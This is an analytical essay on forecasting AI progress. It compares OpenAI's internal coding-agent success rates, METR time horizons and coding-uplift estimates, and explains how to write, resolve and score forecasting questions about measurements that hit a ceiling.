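A company's records of its own agents provide evidence that doesn't rely on benchmarks. OpenAI has published two sets of results on the coding agents its researchers use. For *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimates of how long a person would need, whereas Kwa and colleagues timed people on most of METR's tasks.

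OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can turn these rates into rough time horizons by placing each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a METR-style curve through the two points.

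| Reliability level | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% time horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changes, because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. A forecaster who quotes a growth rate from these records should therefore state the reliability level. The 80% values are far below both task-length bands, so they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Results on shorter tasks would give much better estimates of them.

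Agents succeed much more often with human help. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents finished alone would be less than half of all successes, so the success rate with help would be over 70%. This may partly explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defined the intern as working under human direction.

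### What the records leave out

OpenAI's September chart omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. The rule is reasonable because a success rate of 35% from 50 sessions has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but it can exclude long tasks because they are rare. If researchers started 1,000 sessions in a month and 4% were for tasks longer than a day, the chart would omit those 40 sessions. It would also omit 200 sessions if they came from only 30 users. The omitted results could be good or bad, so the lack of a point for multi-day tasks does not show that agents fail at them.

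The chart also excludes tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If agents clearly succeed at 40 of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 40, and the other 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Long, open-ended tasks are probably harder to judge, so this range is likely to widen as tasks get longer.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices change as agents improve. For example, half of all four-hour tasks might be easy and half hard. In March, agents can do 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so researchers delegate only easy tasks and record a 60% success rate. By October, agents can do 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, and researchers delegate both kinds equally. The recorded rate has risen by 5 points, to 65%, while the rate across all four-hour tasks has risen by 30 points,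 from 35% to 65%.

There is some evidence of such a shift. OpenAI found that its researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks to AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

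A change in the mix of tasks can instead raise the success rates. EconoTimes reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If those were the only two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring from a fifth to a half would lift the overall rate from 36% to 52%, even if the agents were no better. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. Researchers may also have learned to write clearer instructions. To separate these effects, OpenAI would need to run old and new agents on the same sample of past requests.

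Spending on agents is easier to measure but much harder to interpret. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage each used more than $7,000 of computing a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports daily bills of up to $23,000 by November. A researcher can spend that much on one long task or on hundreds of short ones, so forecasters cannot convert these figures into a time horizon.

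### Naam's comparison

Naam used the Epoch index to estimate that the best model on 1 September 2026 had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's internal records (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly misleading about what AI can do in real work, but lists three possible replies: the index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

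We can test the complaint about the index against METR's direct measurements. Claude Mythos Preview had a measured 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours in April. Five more months of growth at METR's doubling times of 131 or 89 days would give 7 to 10 hours, so the index-based estimate is about three to four times too long by METR's trend. But the 3.1 hours was measured without the index and is still 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a poor index can explain only a small part of the gap.

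If Anthropic had the best model in September, comparing it with OpenAI's records would exaggerate the difference. Naam's lower ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, avoid this problem because they use the index scores of each company's own models. An Anthropic lead could therefore account for a factor of about four. Anthropic's agents might also do better on real work than their benchmark scores suggest, but nobody outside the company can check, because Anthropic has not published comparable records.

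Impossible tasks matter most at high reliability levels. If a fifth of the requests are impossible, because of a missing permission or a mistaken idea, even a perfect agent will succeed on only 80%. If that share applies to both of OpenAI's bands, counting only the possible tasks raises the October success rates to 58% and 44%, and the 80% time horizon from 16 minutes to about 44 minutes. Even if half of the requests were impossible, the horizon would rise to only about 4.5 hours, compared with the benchmark figure of about 6.6 hours (33 times 12 minutes) that the model-matched comparison gives for OpenAI. Impossible tasks could close the gap only if they were far more common than seems likely, or much more common among long tasks.

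A bigger part of the explanation may be that the two numbers measure different things.

| | Index-based estimate | OpenAI's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained, with complete instructions | Whatever researchers choose to delegate |
| Success | Usually an automatic check | Completion without human intervention |
| Human time | Skilled people new to the project | An estimate, possibly for someone who knows the project |
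| Weakest point | Conversion to hours above the measured range | Changing tasks and unclear outcomes |

In the test by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's code to do the same tasks. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, a task that takes them 12 minutes might take a skilled newcomer between 1 and 3.6 hours, which would reduce the gap with the benchmark figure from 33-fold to about two- to sevenfold. OpenAI does not state what kind of person its estimates are for.

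Even so, Naam is right that a benchmark time horizon should not be treated as a measure of the work a model can do unaided inside a company. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found a similar gap between benchmark results and real work in *We tried to automate Epoch*, where they tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong and colleagues attribute the gap partly to companies training their models for the benchmarks.

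### Coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project's doubts about what time horizon an Automated Coder needs led it to look for other inputs. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues chose coding uplift as their favourite. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Their simple model assumes that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady pace:

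time to target = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives, and D is the doubling time of the gain (uplift minus 1). Daniel Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U, and five months for D. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival in May 2028.

The target matters less here than it does with time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure in the project's full model, delays the date by less than four months. Today's uplift matters much more, and the evidence conflicts. METR's study of programmers found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4, but Lifland and colleagues think the staff probably overestimate their uplift.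 The forecast date is May 2029 if today's uplift is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4.

Revenue, their other new input, has the advantage that customers pay only for work they value. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth can speed up like this even if each company grows at a constant rate. If one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

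The three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Each method sets only the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. All three share the rest of the AI Futures Model, including its assumptions about how quickly effective compute will grow, so an error there would shift every date in the same direction.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

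METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence of the pace of progress, not its current level. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

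METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the distribution of test task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fit about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so an index can have the same measurement problem as time horizons.

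When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to a forecast about the best model from any company. A twofold speed-up at one company has not yet shown up as a twofold speed-up in time horizons. METR's doubling time for time horizons is 3.6 months, well above half of either earlier estimate (131 days since 2023 or 89 days since 2024).

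People who accept the measured speed-up disagree about how much of it is a one-time jump and how much is faster growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. METR's trend rises by 29 points a year, and dprkay's would rise by roughly 25. At five points per doubling, the difference after a year is less than one doubling.

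The cause of the recent speed-up matters more for longer forecasts. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index went through a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, so the recent change might be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. In that case growth could continue at the new rate without accelerating further, whereas a speed-up caused by AI doing research could lead to further speed-ups. METR's guess that AI causes most of the current acceleration supports the AI research explanation, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

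Anthropic also removed estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures that METR considered important, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said the information could help other developers speed up. According to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. A forecaster should treat the twofold estimate as the judgement of well-informed experts and keep METR's full range of 1.3 to 3.

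The assessment also showed that a company's public statements can be less informative than its private estimates. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

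Forecasters can easily confuse this overall speed-up with uplift. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

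Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about twelvefold, in informal emoji polls, which METR considered very loose evidence. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the simple uplift model would put an Automated Coder about five months away if coding uplift had reached tenfold by November, and 21 months away if it had been twofold, as Kokotajlo estimated in August.

Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's findings as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive of their August model forecasts had given that less than a 4% chance. Their November update compares several proxies for when AI could replace a company's research staff. Extrapolating the growth in self-reported uplift gives mid-2028, while extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Both methods rely on Anthropic's account of its own work, so they are not independent.

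### Weighing proxies that disagree

A forecaster with several proxies can combine them in the following order. The example is an estimate of the 80% time horizon of OpenAI's best model in autumn 2026.

1. Define the quantity before looking at the numbers. "An 80% time horizon on self-contained software tasks, without human help, in hours for a skilled newcomer" is specific enough to show which proxies need converting.

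2. Separate evidence about the current level from evidence about the pace. Index scores and success rates can help to estimate today's time horizon. METR's Anthropic assessment and revenue growth can only inform how fast it will change.

3. Convert each proxy to the chosen quantity and include the error of the conversion. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a work week implies about 8 hours at 80% reliability, if the usual ratio of one fifth holds. The index implies 6.6 hours. OpenAI's 12 minutes becomes about 1.9 hours after multiplying by 9.5, the geometric middle of the 5-to-18 range for newcomers.

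4. Group proxies that share data. The index gets its conversion to hours from METR's time horizons, so the 8 and 6.6 hours count as one piece of evidence at about 7 hours. We might give it a standard error of one doubling and the work records one of 1.5 doublings. These errors are judgements, and the forecaster should state them.

5. Compare the disagreement with the errors. The gap between 7 and 1.9 hours is 1.9 doublings, and the two errors combine to 1.8 doublings (the square root of 1² + 1.5²), so the estimates are compatible. Without the newcomer conversion, the gap between 7 hours and 12 minutes would be 5.1 doublings, almost three times the combined error. A gap that large suggests that the proxies measure different things.

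6. If the estimates are compatible, average their logarithms and weight each by one over its squared error. This gives 4.7 hours, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 15 hours. If they are not compatible, choose the proxy closest to the question. Averaging 7 hours with the unconverted 12 minutes would give 2.3 hours, which describes neither benchmark tasks nor OpenAI's daily work.

7. Repeat the calculation without each proxy in turn. Without the work records the estimate rises to 7 hours, and without the benchmarks it falls to 1.9. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, those two starting points put any later target almost seven months apart, so a forecast that uses the average should show both dates.

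## Writing a forecast that can be settled and scored

In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours and the 20th percentile was 15 hours. The 80th percentile was a time horizon too long for METR to bound accurately, which Cotra estimated would actually be around 40 hours. The first two figures are values that METR would publish, but the 40 hours is an estimate of what models could do, whether or not METR could measure it. A forecast that mixes the two is hard to score, because the published figure can differ from the actual time horizon just when progress is fastest.

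### What models can do and what an evaluator publishes

Cotra got the median by extending the 2019 to 2025 trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raising the result to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that, after ten more months of progress, AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. The new guess for December was over 100 hours "if we could measure this". The revision also changed the question, from what METR would report in January's forecast to what the models could do in March's.

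Faisal relays a time horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra, which falls at the 80th percentile of the January forecast. Cotra called that forecast clearly too conservative in an August review, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). But one outcome in five should land above a forecaster's 80th percentile, so a single result at that level is weak evidence that the forecasting method is bad.

Cotra's March guess is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months the best models would reach about 78 hours by the end of December. METR's usual factor-of-two margin gives a range of 39 to 157 hours, so 100 hours could be too high or too low. Cotra also gave no probability for exceeding 100 hours, so no one could score the guess even with a perfect measurement.

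The answer also depends on which tasks count. Cotra's guess was for tasks like METR's, which do not specify the work in great detail. On extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, Cotra thought agents already had time horizons of more than 100 hours in March. A question about "100-hour software tasks" could therefore have had two answers on the same day if the kind of task was left unspecified.

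The August review shows the same difficulty outside METR's tests. In January, Cotra gave an 80% chance that AI would be able to organize a child's birthday party by the end of the year. In August it was unclear whether AI could do this, because no one had publicly documented a case. Another prediction, that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, was easy to settle because several AI systems got perfect scores at the competition in July.

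Forecasters can also go wrong by letting their views on how capable models will be and on what scores companies will report influence each other. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by AI Digest in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 62%, and the result was 82%. Many of those who explained their forecasts thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores because these would attract scrutiny. A low forecast could therefore mean that someone expected weak models or that they expected companies not to report high scores. Readers could have distinguished these if the survey had asked for separate probabilities for capability and reporting.

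### The poll of METR's staff

In late 2025 Nikola Jurkovic of METR asked colleagues how long the longest time horizon would be by the end of 2026 and how likely the question was to have a clear answer. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32, assuming in both cases that METR would still report something like its current measure. They put the chance of a clear answer at only about 60%, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. A comment on *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, reproduces the results.

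The poll received 12 answers to the first question and 10 to the second, and about half the respondents were technical researchers. A lognormal curve through the two averages has a median of about 22 hours.

The 29% is not the staff's overall probability that models would pass 32 hours. That also depends on what they expected in the other 40% of cases, where METR would have no clear result:

overall chance = 0.6 × 29% + 0.4 × chance when METR has no clear result

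If the chance is also 29% in those cases, the overall figure is 29%. If it is 60%, because METR is more likely to run out of tasks when models are strong, the overall figure is 41%. The poll did not ask for this number. METR eventually published a longer suite, and the result for GPT-6 Astra is above 32 hours, although the usual margin of error extends down to 20 hours.

### How cancelling a question hides fast progress

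Organizers often cancel a forecasting question when they can't determine the answer. This is harmless if cancellation is unrelated to the answer. Near a measurement ceiling the two are usually related, because faster progress is more likely to exceed what the test can measure.

Suppose fast progress has a 40% chance, and the forecasting question about it can be resolved 30% of the time if progress is fast but 90% of the time if it is slow.

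| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Chance of happening and getting an answer | 12% | 54% | 66% |
| Share of answered questions | 18% | 82% | 100% |

Someone who looked only at the answered questions would conclude that fast progress happens 18% of the time, less than half the true rate.

The bias also gives the less accurate forecaster a better score. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On the answered questions, a forecaster who always says 40%, the correct probability, averages 0.20, and one who always says 18% averages 0.15. If no questions had been cancelled, the first would average 0.24 and the second 0.29.

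Market prices have the same problem. If a market refunds all bets when it cancels a question, traders care only about the cases in which the question is answered. In the example, a fair price for fast progress would be 18%, even if every trader believed the true chance was 40%.

Yes-or-no questions about thresholds above the ceiling are an extreme case. Suppose an evaluator can measure up to 16 hours and the question is whether the best time horizon will exceed 32 hours. A result of 10 hours settles the question as no, but a result above 16 hours leaves it open. The question can never resolve as yes, so a forecaster who loses nothing from cancellations should forecast 0%. On Manifold, twelve of the thresholds were above 16 hours. Until METR released longer tasks, they could resolve as yes only on figures that METR called unreliable.

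Resolving questions early can create the opposite bias. In that market, a threshold can resolve as soon as a model passes it, but stays open until the end of the year if none does. Anyone who checked the forecasts in June using only the settled thresholds would find only yes resolutions.

### Rules that forecasters have used

A resolution rule is the written rule that organizers use to settle a forecasting question. AI Digest's survey for 2026 and the Manifold market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* use the same question on the doubling time of METR's time horizons. Another Manifold market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, covers models released by 31 August. The table compares the wording of these two markets with that of the market on the longest time horizon of the year.

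| Question | What settles it | Lower bounds | New task suite | Late results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time in 2026 | A line fitted to record-setting models | Not mentioned | Counts if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty | The judge may include them |
| Longest time horizon in 2026 | The longest that METR has measured | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Longest time horizon by August 2026 | METR's headline result | Not mentioned | The question may be cancelled if METR has no headline result and the suites are hard to compare | Two extra months |

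None of the three covers lower bounds, which can make a result like METR's for Claude Mythos Preview in May hard to settle. Metavert gives that result as "at least 16 hours", with only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks that long, while Malo and colleagues report that the fitted curve gave 17.4 hours. In the August market, 17.4 hours falls in the 16-to-24-hour category, but "at least 16 hours" could also fall in the category for 24 hours or more. In the market for the whole year, 17.4 hours settles "more than 16 hours" as yes, but "at least 16 hours" strictly does not, because it includes exactly 16 hours.

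The doubling-time question is the hardest to cancel. According to a comment on Manifold, the organizers fit a line to the models that set records in the 12 months up to the latest record. If METR had published nothing after Opus 4.6, they would have used seven models, mostly released in 2025, and still got an answer, a doubling time of 3.7 months. Eli Lifland makes the final decision, including whether a new suite is comparable to the old one. That may be hard to judge for METR's November suite, which has more open-ended tasks than its predecessor.

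The August market's deadline was too short. Its two extra months ended on 31 October, but METR published its longer suite on 20 November, so any new result for a model released by August came almost three weeks too late. Such delays are normal. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, but METR published them on 9 November. A rule should therefore specify whether its deadline applies to a model's release, its measurement or the publication of the result.

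The 2025 survey had other problems that forecasters can plan for by setting a rule in advance. Epoch AI reports that one question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category in April, so the organizers had to leave the question unresolved. On RE-Bench, the final score of 1.13 was almost equal to the median forecast of 1.1. But that score came from Gemini 3 Pro's results on five of the seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. The result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch had written its review. The median forecast was 60%, so the change doubled its error.

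### Asking about something the test can measure

A question writer can avoid some of these problems by asking about the 80% time horizon, which stays measurable for longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that a model would achieve by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began.

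| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median forecast, with more than seven months of the year left. At METR's 131-day doubling time, it was about two and a half weeks of progress below the experts' median and just over three weeks below the superforecasters'. If the question had been about the 50% time horizon, the same model would have reached the limit of what the evaluation could measure.

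The two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace models would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the experts' median date was 2030. They may have expected progress to slow, or they may have thought differently about dates than about hours. The medians for two questions also need not describe any one person's view. Organizers who ask both questions can show respondents what their first answer implies and let them revise.

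The new result also came out while people were still answering the survey. Someone who answered 3.4 hours in April was predicting that the record would more than double, but someone who gave that answer on 10 May was predicting a rise of about 10%. A survey should record the date of each answer, so that scorers can compare people who had the same information.

### Wording that covers the difficult cases

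The following rule is for a question about the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model that is public by 31 March 2027. An organizer could use it with other dates or another evaluator.

1. The answer comes from the time horizons that METR publishes by 30 June 2027, including any corrections to earlier figures.
2. If METR reports a time horizon as "at least X", that model counts as "X or more". The same applies if METR gives a figure above X but says that its measurements above X are unreliable.
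3. The answer is the highest figure for any eligible model. If any eligible model has only a lower bound, the answer is the highest figure "or more".
4. If METR changes its task suite, the suite behind its newest headline figures counts, without any conversion from the old one.
5. A model without a published time horizon does not count. But if METR states that such a model is stronger on software tasks than the model with the highest figure, the answer becomes that figure "or more".
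6. If METR gives several figures because of cheating, the one that treats cheating as failure counts.
7. If METR publishes no time horizon for any model released after the question opens, a named judge gives a range for the answer by 31 July 2027 and explains the evidence for it. The organizer does not cancel the question.

The third item applies when one model has a measured value and another has only a lower bound. If METR measures one model at 120 hours and reports another as "at least 100 hours", the second could be at 110 hours or at 300, so the answer is "120 hours or more".

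The fourth item makes the answer depend partly on METR's choice of tasks. If the new suite gives results 1.5 times as long, a forecaster could win or lose without any change in the models. Converting between suites would avoid this, but the organizer cannot know in advance whether METR will test enough models on both. A forecaster should therefore allow for a change of suite.

METR judged Claude Mythos 5 generally better than an early version of Mythos Preview but did not give it a time horizon. Under the fifth item, that judgment would have been a reason to add "or more" to the existing record.

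Under the seventh item, a judge settles a question that would otherwise be cancelled. The judge might be wrong, and two judges might disagree. But these errors can go in either direction, whereas cancellations mostly remove outcomes in which progress was fast.

### Scoring an answer of "16 hours or more"

The logarithmic score can handle both kinds of answer. For a measured result, it is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the category containing the result. For a result known only to be at least c, it is:

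score = ln(1 − F(c))

F(c) is the probability that the forecaster placed below the bound c, so the bracketed term is the probability placed at or above it. A score of zero is perfect, and more negative scores are worse. The formula uses the same idea as the earlier censored fit.

Suppose Ana and Ben both made forecasts for the August market, and METR then reported "at least 16 hours" with a fitted value of 17.4. An organizer who treated the fitted value as a measurement would rank Ana and Ben differently from one who used only the lower bound.

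| Forecaster | Chance of 16 to 24 hours | Chance of 24 hours or more | Score if the answer is 17.4 hours | Score if the answer is 16 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 5% | −2.30 | −1.90 |
| Ben | 2% | 30% | −3.91 | −1.14 |

METR's result could test only whether the time horizon was at least 16 hours, and Ben gave that outcome more than twice as much probability. Scoring the forecasts against 17.4 hours would lower Ben's score for expecting more than 24 hours, although METR could not tell whether the model's time horizon was above or below 24.

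The same calculation works for market prices. Traders gave the two categories covering 16 hours or more a combined 15% in an early snapshot of the August market and 21% in Manifold's later prices. For an answer of "16 hours or more", this change improves the score from −1.90 to −1.56.

A censored score can't be used to test the shape of a forecast's tail. Cotra's January forecast implies roughly a 77% chance of at least 16 hours, which would score −0.26. The score would be the same if the 80th percentile had been 400 hours instead of 40. Organizers should keep the original forecasts, because an evaluator may later test the same model on longer tasks, and more of each forecast could then be scored. They should also compare forecasters only on the same questions. A result of "16 hours or more" covers a wide range and is easier to score well on than a narrow category, so a forecaster who happened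 to answer more questions with that result would look better.

### Choosing the top category

The top category in the August market covered all time horizons of 24 hours or more. Manifold notes that reaching 24 hours corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.7 months, starting from GPT-5 in August 2025. METR later reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would have given about 27 hours by the end of August, in the same category as a time horizon of 500 hours.

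In the doubling-time market, the open category is at the low end of the scale, because shorter doubling times mean faster growth. Traders gave an 18% chance to a doubling time under three months. Starting from five hours, time horizons would reach 80 hours after a year if they doubled every three months, and 320 hours if they doubled every two. The category therefore includes both 320 hours and results just above 80 hours.

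Categories that double in width lose less information. A question for 2027 might use 40 to 80 hours, 80 to 160, 160 to 320, 320 to 640, and 640 or more. The organizer can ask a few people for forecasts beforehand and add categories until the top one gets no more than about 5% of the probability. Respondents who still put a lot of probability there can also give their median for the case where the result falls in that category. If someone gives the top category 20% and a median of 1,000 hours, their forecast implies a 10% chance of more than 1,000 hours.

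The categories should continue past the current measurement ceiling. The forecast can still be scored if the evaluator reports only a lower bound, because scorers can combine the categories above it. If longer tasks arrive in time, as METR's did in November, the organizer will already have forecasts to compare with the results.

### A forecast written out in full

The next example is a forecast for the question with the seven-part rule. It starts from 40 hours in mid-September 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. That allows 1.8 doublings by the end of March, which gives a median of 140 hours.

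The spread comes mainly from the estimated human times. If the tasks that METR records as 40 hours actually take people 20 hours, the earlier doubling time of 5.2 months leads to 48 hours in March. If they take 80 hours, the doubling time of 2.6 months leads to about 450 hours. Treating these two results as a 95% range gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 doublings. Because other errors are possible, the forecast uses a Student t curve, which has heavier tails than a lognormal, and matches it to a lognormal at the median and 80th percentile. The measurement ceiling of 160 hours is an assumption for the example.

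> This forecast is for the longest 50% time horizon, on self-contained software tasks like METR's, of any model public by 31 March 2027. The median is 140 hours and the 90th percentile is about 310 hours. There is a 40% chance that the horizon is above 160 hours, the assumed measurement ceiling. Above that ceiling, the forecast depends on the choice of tail. A Student t curve with three degrees of freedom gives a 4% chance of more than 500 hours, and a lognormal gives 1%. There is a 75% chance that METR publishes a time horizon or a lower bound for a new model by 30 June 2027.

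The 75% comes from giving METR an 85% chance of publishing if the best time horizon is below 160 hours and a 60% chance if it is above. If METR publishes, the chance that the time horizon is above 160 hours falls from 40% to 32%. A trader in a market that refunds cancelled bets should use the 32%, and a company deciding how to prepare for models above 160 hours should use the 40%. If METR reports "160 hours or more", the forecast scores ln(0.4), or −0.92.

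A reader also needs to know what evidence would change the forecast and by how much:

| New evidence | New median |
|---|---|
| METR finds that tasks recorded as 40 hours take people 20 | 48 hours |
| The doubling time since September turns out to be 131 days | 114 hours |
| A model released at the end of December measures 160 hours | Up to 285 hours |

The last row is marked "up to" because 285 hours assumes that the new measurement is exactly right. A forecaster who weights the new result and the old trend equally on a log scale would move the median to about 200 hours. A December result near 78 hours would leave the median unchanged, since the trend already predicts that result.
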